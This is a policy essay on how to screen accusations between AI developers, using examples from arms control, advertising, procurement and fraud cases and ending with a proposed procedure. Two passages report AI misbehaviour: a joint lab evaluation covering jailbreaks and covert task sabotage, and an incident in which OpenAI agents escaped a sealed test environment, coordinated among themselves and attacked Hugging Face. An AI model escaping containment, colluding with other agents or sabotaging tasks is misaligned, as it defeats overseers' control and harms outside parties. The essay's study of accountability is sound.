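Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an accuser would need at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council to vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request. A member's absence therefore makes an inspection less likely, the opposite of its effect under the chemical treaty. Nobody has tested the rule, because the treaty is not in force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

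Suppose governments request 100 inspections, and 40 of the requests concern real breaches. Under the chemical treaty's rule, the council can only stop inspections. If it blocks five obviously abusive requests, inspectors visit all 40 guilty sites and 55 innocent ones. If the council instead had to approve each inspection, and approved 28 of the sound requests and 12 of the unfounded ones, inspectors would visit 43 fewer innocent sites but miss 12 breaches. With these invented figures, the treaty's rule is better if missing a breach does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as searching an innocent site.

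The better rule also depends on what council members can find out before they vote. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the test-ban treaty has a worldwide network of sensors whose data every member state can examine. A chemical plant hidden in an ordinary factory may give no such signal. Council members voting on whether to inspect it would have to rely largely on whether they trusted the accuser, and many would vote with their allies.

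A request for an inspection under the test-ban treaty must rest on technical data from the sensor network or a government's own instruments, so a defector's story alone would not be enough. The penalties for abuse are also heavier. The council could charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, and bar it from serving on the council for a time.

### The forged uranium papers

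The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has no spies and often relies on intelligence from governments. In December 2002 the United States publicly accused Iraq of hiding attempts to buy uranium from Niger. The agency asked for the evidence and received copies of the documents on 4 February 2003, a week after President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

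The papers described a deal for 500 tonnes of uranium a year. The agency's staff soon noticed that a letter dated October 2000 carried the supposed signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another letter, supposedly from Niger's president, cited the 1965 constitution instead of the one adopted in 1999. The agency also compared the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government, interviewed Iraqi officials and consulted outside experts. On 7 March its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". The United States and its allies invaded Iraq 13 days later.

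The agency could show that the papers were forged without finding out who forged them or why. But it needed to see the papers, because a summary saying that Niger had agreed to sell uranium would not have revealed that the wrong minister's signature was on them. An Italian journalist had given copies to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, almost four months before the agency received them. If American officials had passed them on at once, the agency could probably have exposed the forgery before the president's speech.

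A claim can be true even if a document supporting it is forged. A British inquiry concluded in 2004 that Britain had intelligence about Iraq's interest in African uranium that was separate from the forged documents. But the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

### Intelligence on Iran

In 2005 the IAEA received more than 1,000 pages of documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on nuclear weapons. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it could not see many of the originals. The governments that had supplied the documents limited what the agency could share. These limits would have made it hard for an innocent country to defend itself, but a guilty one could have used the originals to identify the source.

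The agency spent years comparing the documents with its own inspections, interviews, and information from more than ten countries. It checked whether the technical details, names and dates were consistent, and in 2011 it judged the information credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies and scientific work.

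A later accusation was easier to check. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Iran had kept nuclear material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. He strongly opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and had an interest in discrediting it. Inspectors took samples at the site in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. But Netanyahu's public announcement had given Iran more than four months to clean the site before they took the samples.

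### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that he had worked on a project to make biological weapons in trucks, which would have been very hard for inspectors to find. The Americans knew him by the code name Curveball.

The Germans did not let the CIA question him before the war. They passed his account to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on it without checking whether he was reliable. Analysts at other agencies could read many of these reports about the trucks, but the reports did not corroborate each other because they all relied on what he had said.

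In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that four sources had described such mobile facilities. A presidential commission found in 2005 that Curveball had supplied virtually all the intelligence about the facilities and had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of the other three sources, an Iraqi major, a fabricator, but its warning had not reached the people preparing Powell's speech. Another of the three withdrew his story after the war.

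Several parties had reasons to keep supporting the story. Curveball wanted asylum, the Germans wanted to protect their source, and the American government was making a case for war. They would have had these reasons even if none of them knew the story was false. Nobody outside the agencies could tell whether Powell's four sources were independent.

Curveball had said that trucks entered one building through doors at its end. UN inspectors did not check the building until a few days after Powell's speech, when they found a wall in the way. American satellite pictures had shown the wall earlier, but analysts had suspected that it was temporary or a trick. In 2011 Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

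Curveball had worked at the site, so he could describe it convincingly. A former engineer at an AI developer could likewise mix an invented story about a skipped test with accurate details about the office, the staff and the test's name. Those details would show that she had worked there, but an investigator would still need the test records to check her story.

### What proposals for AI agreements borrow

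Researchers who design international agreements on AI want to use some of the same methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Three involve security features in AI chips or devices attached to them. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These last three could begin soonest because they need little new technology.

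The whistleblower programmes would be narrow in scope and keep reports out of public view, which should also discourage some false ones. Baker and colleagues are cautious about how well the programmes would work, since this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The effectiveness of interviews depends on whether staff can lie undetected. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them. These are mostly worries that guilty countries will escape detection. The concern that third parties find national intelligence hard to verify applies equally to false accusations.

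Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective and cite strong precedent for them. But the precedents for relying on human sources also include Curveball, the Iraqi defector who fabricated claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories.

The human methods are also less independent than they look. An engineer might tell the same story to a whistleblower programme, an interviewer and a foreign intelligence officer. Three of the six methods would then indicate a violation on one person's word. Officials could avoid this by asking each supplier, in confidence, where its information came from.

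The technical methods could provide a better check. If a whistleblower says that a company never ran a required biological-weapons test, reliable records of what its chips did could confirm or refute her claim, much as the samples did at Turquzabad. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these methods until researchers make substantial progress. In the meantime, governments would have to rely mostly on people in the cases where a technical check would be most useful.

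They also discuss how to act on ambiguous findings, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement when the same tool can both check compliance and punish a violation. This would limit the damage from a false report but wouldn't make the report easier to recognise as false. They note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. But an innocent company might also refuse, to keep its model secret, unless it could answer the charge another way, such as through managed access.

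*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban the largest training runs and some AI research. Governments would use intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find hidden chips, and interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

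The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council. If one accused the other and the council used the chemical treaty's rule, neither could vote, so nobody could stop an abusive request. If an inspection instead needed both votes, the accused could block it. Scher and colleagues allow for more members and would support each country's own efforts to check the other, so that neither relied on the council alone. But each might then act on intelligence that the other could not examine. The proposed responses to a violation include sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the other side's work, so a mistake like the one about Curveball's trucks could do serious harm.

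## How advertising, procurement and fraud cases treat complaints from competitors

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, so there are no figures from arms control on how often such requests are justified. Figures are available from three American systems in which companies regularly challenge competitors' advertisements, contest government contracts that competitors have won, and accuse competitors of defrauding the government.

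### Advertising

The National Advertising Division (NAD) checks whether national advertisements are truthful. It belongs to an independent non-profit, according to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, and companies use it as a cheaper and quicker alternative to a false-advertising suit.

Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), anyone may complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD) except a law firm or similar body acting for an undisclosed client, and NAD tells the advertiser who complained. Burson-Marsteller could not have used this system against Google without naming Facebook. BBB National Programs says it charges between $8,400 and $50,400 for a standard complaint in 2026, depending mainly on the complaining company's revenue, and can waive the fee for hardship.

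The advertiser must support its claims with evidence. The challenger must show the advertiser everything it submits, and NAD returns any material the challenger wants to keep from the advertiser. The advertiser can withhold trade secrets from the challenger but must give it a summary of the methods and results. A company therefore cannot use a complaint to obtain a competitor's trade secrets, but it can still criticise how the competitor ran a test.

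Both companies agree to keep the case confidential while it lasts, and NAD can drop the case if either one tells outsiders about it. NAD publishes the decision, but neither company may issue a press release about it or use it in advertising. NAD can turn away complaints that lack merit, but a challenger that files a bad complaint is not fined and loses only its fee.

NAD's staff decide simple cases within 20 business days. A standard case takes about 14 weeks if both sides use all the time they are allowed. The losing advertiser can appeal to a panel of five people, three of whom come from companies that advertise. Nobody whose employer competes directly with the advertiser may sit on the panel. NAD cannot enforce its decisions. If an advertiser refuses to take part or ignores a decision, NAD can refer the case to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission, which may decline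 to act.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 106 closed cases that competitors brought. Of these, 23 were checks on whether an advertiser had complied with an earlier decision, and 83 were new challenges. NAD found all the claims supported in five of the new challenges, and in 60 the advertiser was to change or drop at least some claims. NAD closed another 12 for administrative reasons and referred six to the government. Leaving out those 18, competitors got at least part of what they wanted in 60 of 65 new challenges (92%). The appeal panels upheld NAD in all eight appeals they heard that year.

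By coincidence, 92% is also the share of drug makers' petitions that the Food and Drug Administration denied in the study by Carrier and Minniti. Companies are probably not that much more honest in complaints about competitors' advertising than in petitions about competitors' drugs. The outcomes differ largely because NAD makes the accused company prove its case, so an advertiser with a true claim will lose if it never ran a proper study.

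Some advertisers also withdraw a claim before NAD has examined it. Midi Health, which treats menopause, had advertised that 91% of its patients found relief within two months. It withdrew the claim during the inquiry, so NAD never decided whether it was true, but for compliance purposes NAD treats such claims as if it had recommended dropping them, according to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Challenge Midi Health Permanently Discontinues Challenged Claims* (2026).

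Unlike the figures on drug petitions, NAD's figures allow a comparison between complaints from rivals and cases that a neutral body chose. About a fifth of NAD's cases come from its own monitoring. In 2025, 24 of these ended with a finding on the claims or a promise to change them, and in all 24 the advertiser had to change or drop something. Rivals' complaints led to such changes nearly as often. NAD and rivals both choose advertisements that they expect to fail, so these results are a poor guide to advertising in general. But they suggest that a commercial motive need not make complaints much worse if the accuser has to pay, show its evidence and keep quiet.

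Three of the five complete failures were complaints by GuruNanda, an oral-care company, about Procter & Gamble's Crest brand. It partly succeeded in a fourth case about Crest. In the same year, GuruNanda won changes in two cases against another competitor, Oral Essentials, and had to change its own advertising after Oral Essentials complained. A regulator scoring GuruNanda's record as an accuser would get very different results depending on which competitor's cases it counted.

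NAD already handles claims about AI. In 2025 it told Microsoft to modify a productivity claim about its Copilot assistant, because the supporting study had measured only whether people felt more productive. If developer A advertised that it tests every model for biological-weapons risks, developer B could ask NAD to make A prove it. NAD might decline, since it can refuse cases that are too technical for it to analyse. A promise that appears only in a safety framework also may not count as advertising.

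### Government contracts

A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The protest is formally against the agency that awarded the contract, but the winner can join in to defend the award. Filing costs a few hundred dollars, though lawyers cost far more.

The protester usually has ten days to file after it learns of a problem. It must state specific facts, and the agency then has to produce its records of the decision. These often include the winner's prices and technical plans, so GAO generally lets only outside lawyers and experts check them for errors, and they must promise not to share them with the protester.

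If the protester files quickly enough, the agency must normally keep the contract on hold until the case ends. GAO has 100 days to decide, and it reports meeting this limit for every protest in the 2026 fiscal year, apart from extensions for a 43-day government shutdown. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies almost always accept its recommendations, and none refused one, even in part, in 2026.

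In a 2025 case, the Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals and told bidders that the equipment had to be certified when they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov bid about $300 million with a certified terminal. The Air Force awarded the contract to iGov Technologies, which bid about $180 million with a terminal that still had to be modified and recertified. ATP protested, and nobody disputed that iGov's terminal was uncertified.

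However, ATP had missed the deadline for an automatic hold, which was five days after the agency explained its decision, so iGov kept working during the protest. When GAO upheld the protest and recommended that the Air Force reconsider the bids or start again, the Air Force replied that this would now cost too much and delay equipment that it needed. It left the contract with iGov and agreed to pay only what ATP had spent on the protest. GAO (2025) found that ATP would have offered a better terminal if it had known that certification could wait, and concluded that ATP had been left with "no effective relief".

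Penalties for abuse are rare. In 2016 GAO barred a company called Latvian Connection from filing protests for one year. The company had filed about 150 protests in one fiscal year, many of them over contracts it had no real prospect of performing.

The outcome figures depend heavily on the measure used. The *sustain rate* is the share of decided protests in which GAO agrees with the protester. The *effectiveness rate* is the share of cases in which the protester gets some relief, including those where the agency backs down voluntarily. The 2026 figures come from a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026), and the earlier ones come from GAO.

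| Fiscal year | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 581 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |
| 2026 | 412 | 43 | 10% | about 50% |

The jump in 2023 came mostly from a large group of protests about a single procurement. The 10% sustain rate for 2026 is the lowest in GAO's annual reports, which go back to 2001. Even so, about half of protesters obtained some relief. GAO decided only about a quarter of the cases it closed. For every 100 closed cases, it sustained two or three protests, while agencies voluntarily took corrective action in more than 40.

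Agencies do not report why they back down. An agency may have found a mistake, or it may have decided that redoing part of an evaluation was easier than defending it with the contract on hold.

### Fraud against the government

The False Claims Act allows a private person or company to sue somebody who has defrauded the federal government and to keep part of the money recovered. Most of these plaintiffs are insiders, but competitors can sue too. Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, accused its competitor Sigma of avoiding import duties on Chinese fittings by describing them wrongly to customs. The government declined to take over the case, but Island won, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $26 million. As a company in the same trade, Island was well placed to recognise that the descriptions were wrong.

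The plaintiff files the lawsuit under seal, so the public and the defendant don't learn of it, and gives the Justice Department essentially all its evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges often extend it, sometimes for years, while the department investigates. The department can then take over the case or leave the plaintiff to pursue it alone. A defendant who loses owes up to three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The plaintiff normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

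A judge may dismiss a case because the plaintiffs' side broke the seal, but may also choose a lesser penalty. The Supreme Court held this in *State Farm v. United States ex rel. Rigsby* (2016), where the plaintiffs' lawyer had given sealed evidence to journalists.

Other rules stop people from claiming a reward for what the government already knows. Only the first person to report a particular fraud can sue over it. Courts will generally dismiss a case based on facts already disclosed in the news media or certain federal proceedings, unless the plaintiff has independent knowledge that adds something significant. The government can also end a weak or inconvenient case over the plaintiff's objections. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023) that the government can do this even if it joins the case only later, and that judges should nearly always grant its request.

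The plaintiff must describe the fraud in detail from the start, and a judge or jury decides the case if the parties don't settle. If the government stays out and the defendant wins, the plaintiff may have to pay the defendant's legal fees, but that standard is hard to meet because the lawsuit must have been clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or mainly meant to harass.

Private plaintiffs filed almost 1,300 of these lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year, a record. The Justice Department does not count competitors separately, so nobody can calculate their success rate from its figures. The department has historically joined between a fifth and a quarter of all private plaintiffs' cases. Roughly nine in ten of the cases it joined produced a payment, compared with about one in ten of the cases it did not join.

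The department may decline a sound case because the sum is small or its lawyers are busy, so we can't conclude that most of the cases it declines are false. It picks strong cases, but its involvement also makes a case stronger, because defendants are more likely to settle when they face government investigators. In 2025 a judge ordered the drug maker Janssen to pay $1.64 billion in a case the government had declined to join, and Janssen appealed.

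An AI developer would face such a lawsuit only if government money was involved, for instance if A sold a model to the Pentagon and falsely certified that it had run a test that mattered to the purchase. B might also be unable to use its best evidence. A comparison of A's published framework with its published safety report is easy to check, but some courts treat public websites as news media, so a judge could dismiss a case based on that comparison because the information was already public.

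### Why the success rates are not comparable

| System | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NAD, new competitor challenges, 2025 | The advertiser is to change or drop at least one claim | 92% of cases with a finding or a change |
| GAO, 2026 | GAO finds that the agency made a harmful error | 10% of decided protests |
| GAO, 2026 | The protester gets any relief | About 50% of cases |
| False Claims Act, government joins | The defendant pays | Roughly 90%, all plaintiffs |
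| False Claims Act, government declines | The defendant pays | Roughly 10%, all plaintiffs |

None of these figures shows how often accusations of wrongdoing are true. A sustained protest usually means the agency evaluated the bids badly, and the winning competitor may have done nothing wrong, as seems to have been true of iGov. False Claims Act settlements usually include no admission of fraud.

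When agencies concede protests early, the sustain rate can be far lower than the share of protests that were sound. Suppose companies file 100 protests, of which 50 are sound. Agencies concede 45 of the sound ones and three of the others. GAO then decides the remaining 52 correctly and sustains five. The sustain rate is about 10%, but 53 protesters get some relief.

Now suppose only ten of the 100 protests are sound, but agencies concede five of the sound ones and 43 of the unsound ones to avoid delay. GAO again decides the remaining 52 and sustains five, so 53 protesters again get relief. An observer who saw only GAO's figures could not tell whether half or a tenth of the protests were sound.

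Finding out would require an independent review of a random sample of the conceded cases. No such review appears to exist for bid protests. A body that receives complaints about AI developers could plan for one from the start by requiring any developer that settles a complaint to record confidentially whether the allegation was true.

### Better complaints or just fewer

A rule improves complaints if it discourages unfounded ones more than sound ones. Requiring accusers to show their evidence to the accused probably does this, because the accused is most likely to notice an invented fact or a missing page. This requirement is less suitable for insiders, whose documents may identify them. GAO's practice of showing records only to outside lawyers also helps, because a company that wants a competitor's secrets can't get them by filing a protest.

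The limits on publicity probably help too, because they keep competitors from using weak complaints to get headlines but still let them get a decision on strong ones. NAD's approach has an advantage over the False Claims Act's seal because NAD finishes within months. If a safety complaint stayed secret for three years, the model it concerned might no longer be in use.

Fees mostly reduce the number of complaints. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford NAD's top standard fee, but it would be most of a year's income for a group as small as the Midas Project was when OpenAI subpoenaed it. The bar on complaints based on public information also reduces the number. It makes sense when the government is paying for new information, but it would be a poor rule for AI safety, where anyone can check a complaint based on published documents.

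Short filing deadlines make it harder to save an accusation for a damaging moment, but they also defeat sound complaints, as ATP found. ATP's victory was worth little without the automatic hold, but the hold also lets an existing supplier profit from a hopeless protest if the agency keeps paying that supplier while the new contract is delayed.

GAO's recent experience gives little sign that demanding more evidence at the outset improves complaints. In August 2025, its decision in Warfighter Focused Logistics set a stricter standard for what a protest must contain. Filings fell by 6% the next year, but Crowell & Moring saw no significant increase in dismissals. The sustain rate fell from 14% to 10%, when it should have risen if the stricter standard had mainly discouraged weak protests. The standard's effect is hard to isolate, because the shutdown also reduced filings, some companies seem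 to have taken their protests to court instead, and agencies may have conceded more of the strong cases before GAO could decide them.

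## A screening procedure for accusations between AI developers

Nobody sorts accusations between AI developers the way the National Advertising Division (NAD) sorts complaints about advertisements. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a developer that skips a safety test may break European law. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, and by summer 2026 it had opened several routes for reporting a breach.

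### Who can complain in the EU

Article 89(2) of the AI Act lets *downstream providers*, companies that build a product on somebody else's model, complain that the model's provider has broken its duties, including the duty to evaluate. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the claim. The Commission encourages supporting documents and treats complaints as confidential.

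Developer B usually can't use this route against developer A, because B builds on its own models. B would qualify if it also sold a product that ran on A's model, such as a coding tool, but then it would be accusing its own supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused can read the file to prepare a defence.

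According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, any company can complain under Article 85, even one with no connection to the accused. But Article 85 covers AI systems, the products built on models, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes alleged breaches of the rules for the models themselves. A rival that suspects A of skipping a test therefore has no formal way to complain unless it is also A's customer. It can still write to the AI Office, but unlike a downstream provider, it would have no right to comment before the Commission closes a case that its complaint started.

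An engineer at A has a better option in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets her report anonymously and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office opened it in November 2025 to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). At first she had no legal protection if her employer retaliated. The Commission said this protection would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

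A scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under the European Commission's *Article 90* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is advanced enough to fall under the strictest rules. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Scientific Panel Is Now Active*, so an alert needs 31 votes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider and requires their declarations of interest to be published. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert, and the panel can correct or withdraw it.

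B could take its evidence to the panel, whose members would have to find it convincing before they put their own names to it. But alerts are about dangerous models, so an accusation that A skipped a test on a harmless model would be hard to treat as an alert.

Once the AI Office takes up a case, it has powers no rival has. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the same access to a model that A's own employees have, and can make A switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Before it appoints an outside expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, including contracts with B as well as A.

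### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each used the other's ordinary developer interface and relaxed some of its own filters so that the other could complete its tests. They published the results on the same day in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, attempts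 to get a model to ignore its safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

The favourable findings are easy to believe because neither company had a commercial reason to praise the other. They also exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. A developer that tests a rival's model without being asked could likewise share its results with the rival before publishing them.

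Even so, unfamiliarity with the other company's models distorted some results. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test of whether models could secretly sabotage a task, Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of that difference to their own set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps. An honest rival can therefore make the accused developer's models look safer or more dangerous than they are.

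The cooperation also depended on goodwill. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that on 1 August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. OpenAI said it used the access for standard comparisons and safety work. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, which could help independent testers who fear losing access in the same way.

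OpenAI wanted AI labs to "continue to hold each other accountable". Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because the exercises take so much organising. They thought that publishing the tests for others to use would be easier to expand. Neither approach would reveal that a developer had skipped a test.

### Outsiders with access to a developer's records

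An investigator needs a company's records to find out what happened inside it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a sealed test environment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face could detect the break-in, but it could not have counted those messages from its own servers.

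OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because the attack was already public. A developer accused of something nobody else has noticed has much less reason to share its files.

In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could look for a test record on the day an accusation arrived, without negotiating for access first. But an evaluator who has worked alongside A's staff for a year may find it awkward to report them. The outside auditors that the White House accord calls for could also check records, but the accord sets up no body to receive one signatory's complaint about another.

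### Attracting reports and sorting them

Investigators also need people to tell them where to look. Beri and Baker took their 30 whistleblowers from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. At least a third of the whistleblowers had a grudge, so a grudge is no reason to ignore a report. But the sample consists of successful reports, so it can't show how often people with grudges make things up.

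At least 43% of the whistleblowers had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. People who stayed silent may have been more afraid. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to their choice of famous cases, which are less likely to involve an anonymous source.

They studied how to attract reports but said little about how to sort them, beyond recommending enough staff and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sort those tips, which would be roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee a year.

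A rival can benefit from a false report long before anyone decides whether it is true, so the screening procedure has to limit what the rival gains in the meantime. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as few succeed, but that seems right only if punishing innocent companies is the only harm.

### The procedure

The procedure below combines methods from the fields covered so far, and nobody has adopted it. Each step has a precedent, but none of the precedents was designed for accusations between AI developers.

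A neutral body, either an independent non-profit or part of a regulator, would receive the accusations, as NAD does for advertising. A regulator is better because it can demand records, while a non-profit can only ask for them. Also, the federal trade-secret immunity would not protect an insider who gave documents to a private body.

B, the accuser, would then have to disclose that it competes with A, whether it has paid the source or offered her a job, and whom else it has told. NAD already refuses complaints from law firms acting for undisclosed clients. Without these disclosures, A might have to go to court to find out, as Deel did over Rippling's agreements with Keith O'Brien. The body should also ask where B heard the claim, so that it doesn't count one engineer's story as several separate reports, as American officials did with Curveball's.

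Next, the body would grade the evidence by how easily someone else could check it. The test-ban treaty does something similar by requiring technical data for an inspection request.

| What the accuser provides | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | A's framework promises a test that its safety report omits | Ask A for the test record |
| A repeatable experiment | B gives its method and results for a test of A's model | Have an independent laboratory repeat it |
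| A first-hand account | An engineer names the test, the date and the missing file | Order A to preserve its records, then ask for them |
| A second-hand account | B repeats what the engineer said | Try to reach the engineer |
| An inference | B thinks A released its model too quickly | Make A more likely to face a routine check |

The body would also keep each company's secrets from the other. B would never see A's records, just as companies that protest to the Government Accountability Office usually can't see the winner's technical plans. A, however, may need to see B's evidence to defend itself. In the EU, outside lawyers and experts for the accused can read the unredacted file but may not share it with their client. If they go to work for the accused or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

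A would get to reply before the body reached a finding. The EU rules allow at least 21 days for a reply to preliminary findings, which is reasonable for an argument about what a framework means. A should have much less time to say whether a test record exists, so that it can't use the delay to write one.

Someone with access would then compare A's reply with the original files. METR's investigation is a precedent, and so is the chemical weapons treaty's rule against using inspectors from the accusing or accused country. To make tampering harder, developers could give the body a *hash* of every test record when they release a model. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone edits the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents. A developer could still submit the hash of a fake record, but it would have to create the fake before anyone accused it.

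The response should depend on how likely the accusation is to be true and what the response costs. Suppose withdrawing A's model for two weeks would cost A $14 million. If A skipped the test, leaving the model on sale during those weeks would do an expected $100 million of harm. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the accusation is more than 14% likely to be true. If restricting the model's answers about biology would cost only $1 million and prevent $80 million of the harm, the restriction would be worthwhile if the accusation were more than 1.25% likely to be true.

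On these invented figures, even the rival in the earlier example, whose accusations were right 25% of the time, could get A's model withdrawn without evidence. But if an accusation alone were enough, B would make more accusations and a smaller share would be true. The body should therefore start with measures that impose little burden, and withdraw a model only after it has checked something for itself. The EU rules roughly follow this principle. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only after a prima facie finding that the provider broke the rules.

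Finally, the body would penalise accusers who acted with actual malice, as defamation law defines it. It could fine a company and suspend its right to complain, as the test-ban treaty would allow against governments. It would not fine companies for honest mistakes, but it would record how each company's accusations turned out.

### One allegation, true and false

Suppose an engineer at A tells a recruiter at B that A released its latest model without running the biological-weapons test it had promised. B advises her to find her own lawyer and reports her claim to the body, which in this example belongs to a regulator. B discloses that it competes with A and has offered her a job. The body grades the report as a second-hand account and asks B to give her the address of its anonymous inbox. Two days later, the engineer writes to the inbox, naming the team that should have run the test and the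 folder that should hold the results.

The body orders A to preserve its files and asks for the results of all five tests in its framework within 48 hours. Asking for all five makes it harder for A to guess who talked.

If the accusation is true, A produces four sets of results. In place of the fifth, it offers a test of an earlier version of the model and argues that the two versions are nearly identical. The examiner confirms that A tested a different version from the one it released. While A prepares its argument about what the framework requires, the body has A restrict the model's answers about biology and run the missing test. Even if the model passes, A has broken its commitment if the framework promised a test of the released version. In that case, the body publishes both the breach and the test result, and tells B nothing beyond what it publishes.

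The accusation could be false because an outside contractor ran the test two weeks before the release and A kept the results in a folder that the engineer couldn't open. In that case, the examiner compares A's copy of the results with the contractor's and checks that they are for the right version of the model. The body closes the case within a week. It tells A, B and the engineer that the test took place, and offers to publish this if the rumour has spread. The body penalises nobody, because the engineer described what she could see and B repeated it accurately.

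B would deserve a penalty if she had told its recruiter about the contractor and B had left that out. The body would probably learn this only by questioning her itself.

### Urgent dangers and enforced silence

A 21-day reply period is too long for an emergency such as the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. If B believes that A's model is causing serious harm, it should warn A and the authorities immediately and complete the forms later. The body could then order emergency restrictions that expire after 72 hours unless an examiner finds some support for the claim. The short duration of the restrictions and a record of how often B had claimed an emergency should discourage it from describing every complaint as one.

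Confidentiality creates the opposite risk, that a slow body could keep a true accusation from the public. B should have to keep quiet for only 30 days. After that, the body would publish what it had checked and what remained open, or B would be free to speak. The duty of silence should bind only companies that choose to use the procedure, and should never apply to journalists, insiders or groups working from public documents, such as the Midas Project.

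B could also ignore the body and go straight to a newspaper. A company with a weak claim will often prefer that, since a reporter can't demand A's test records. The procedure can't stop this, but reporters could ask B why it hadn't taken its claim to the body, which could check it.

### Control of the body

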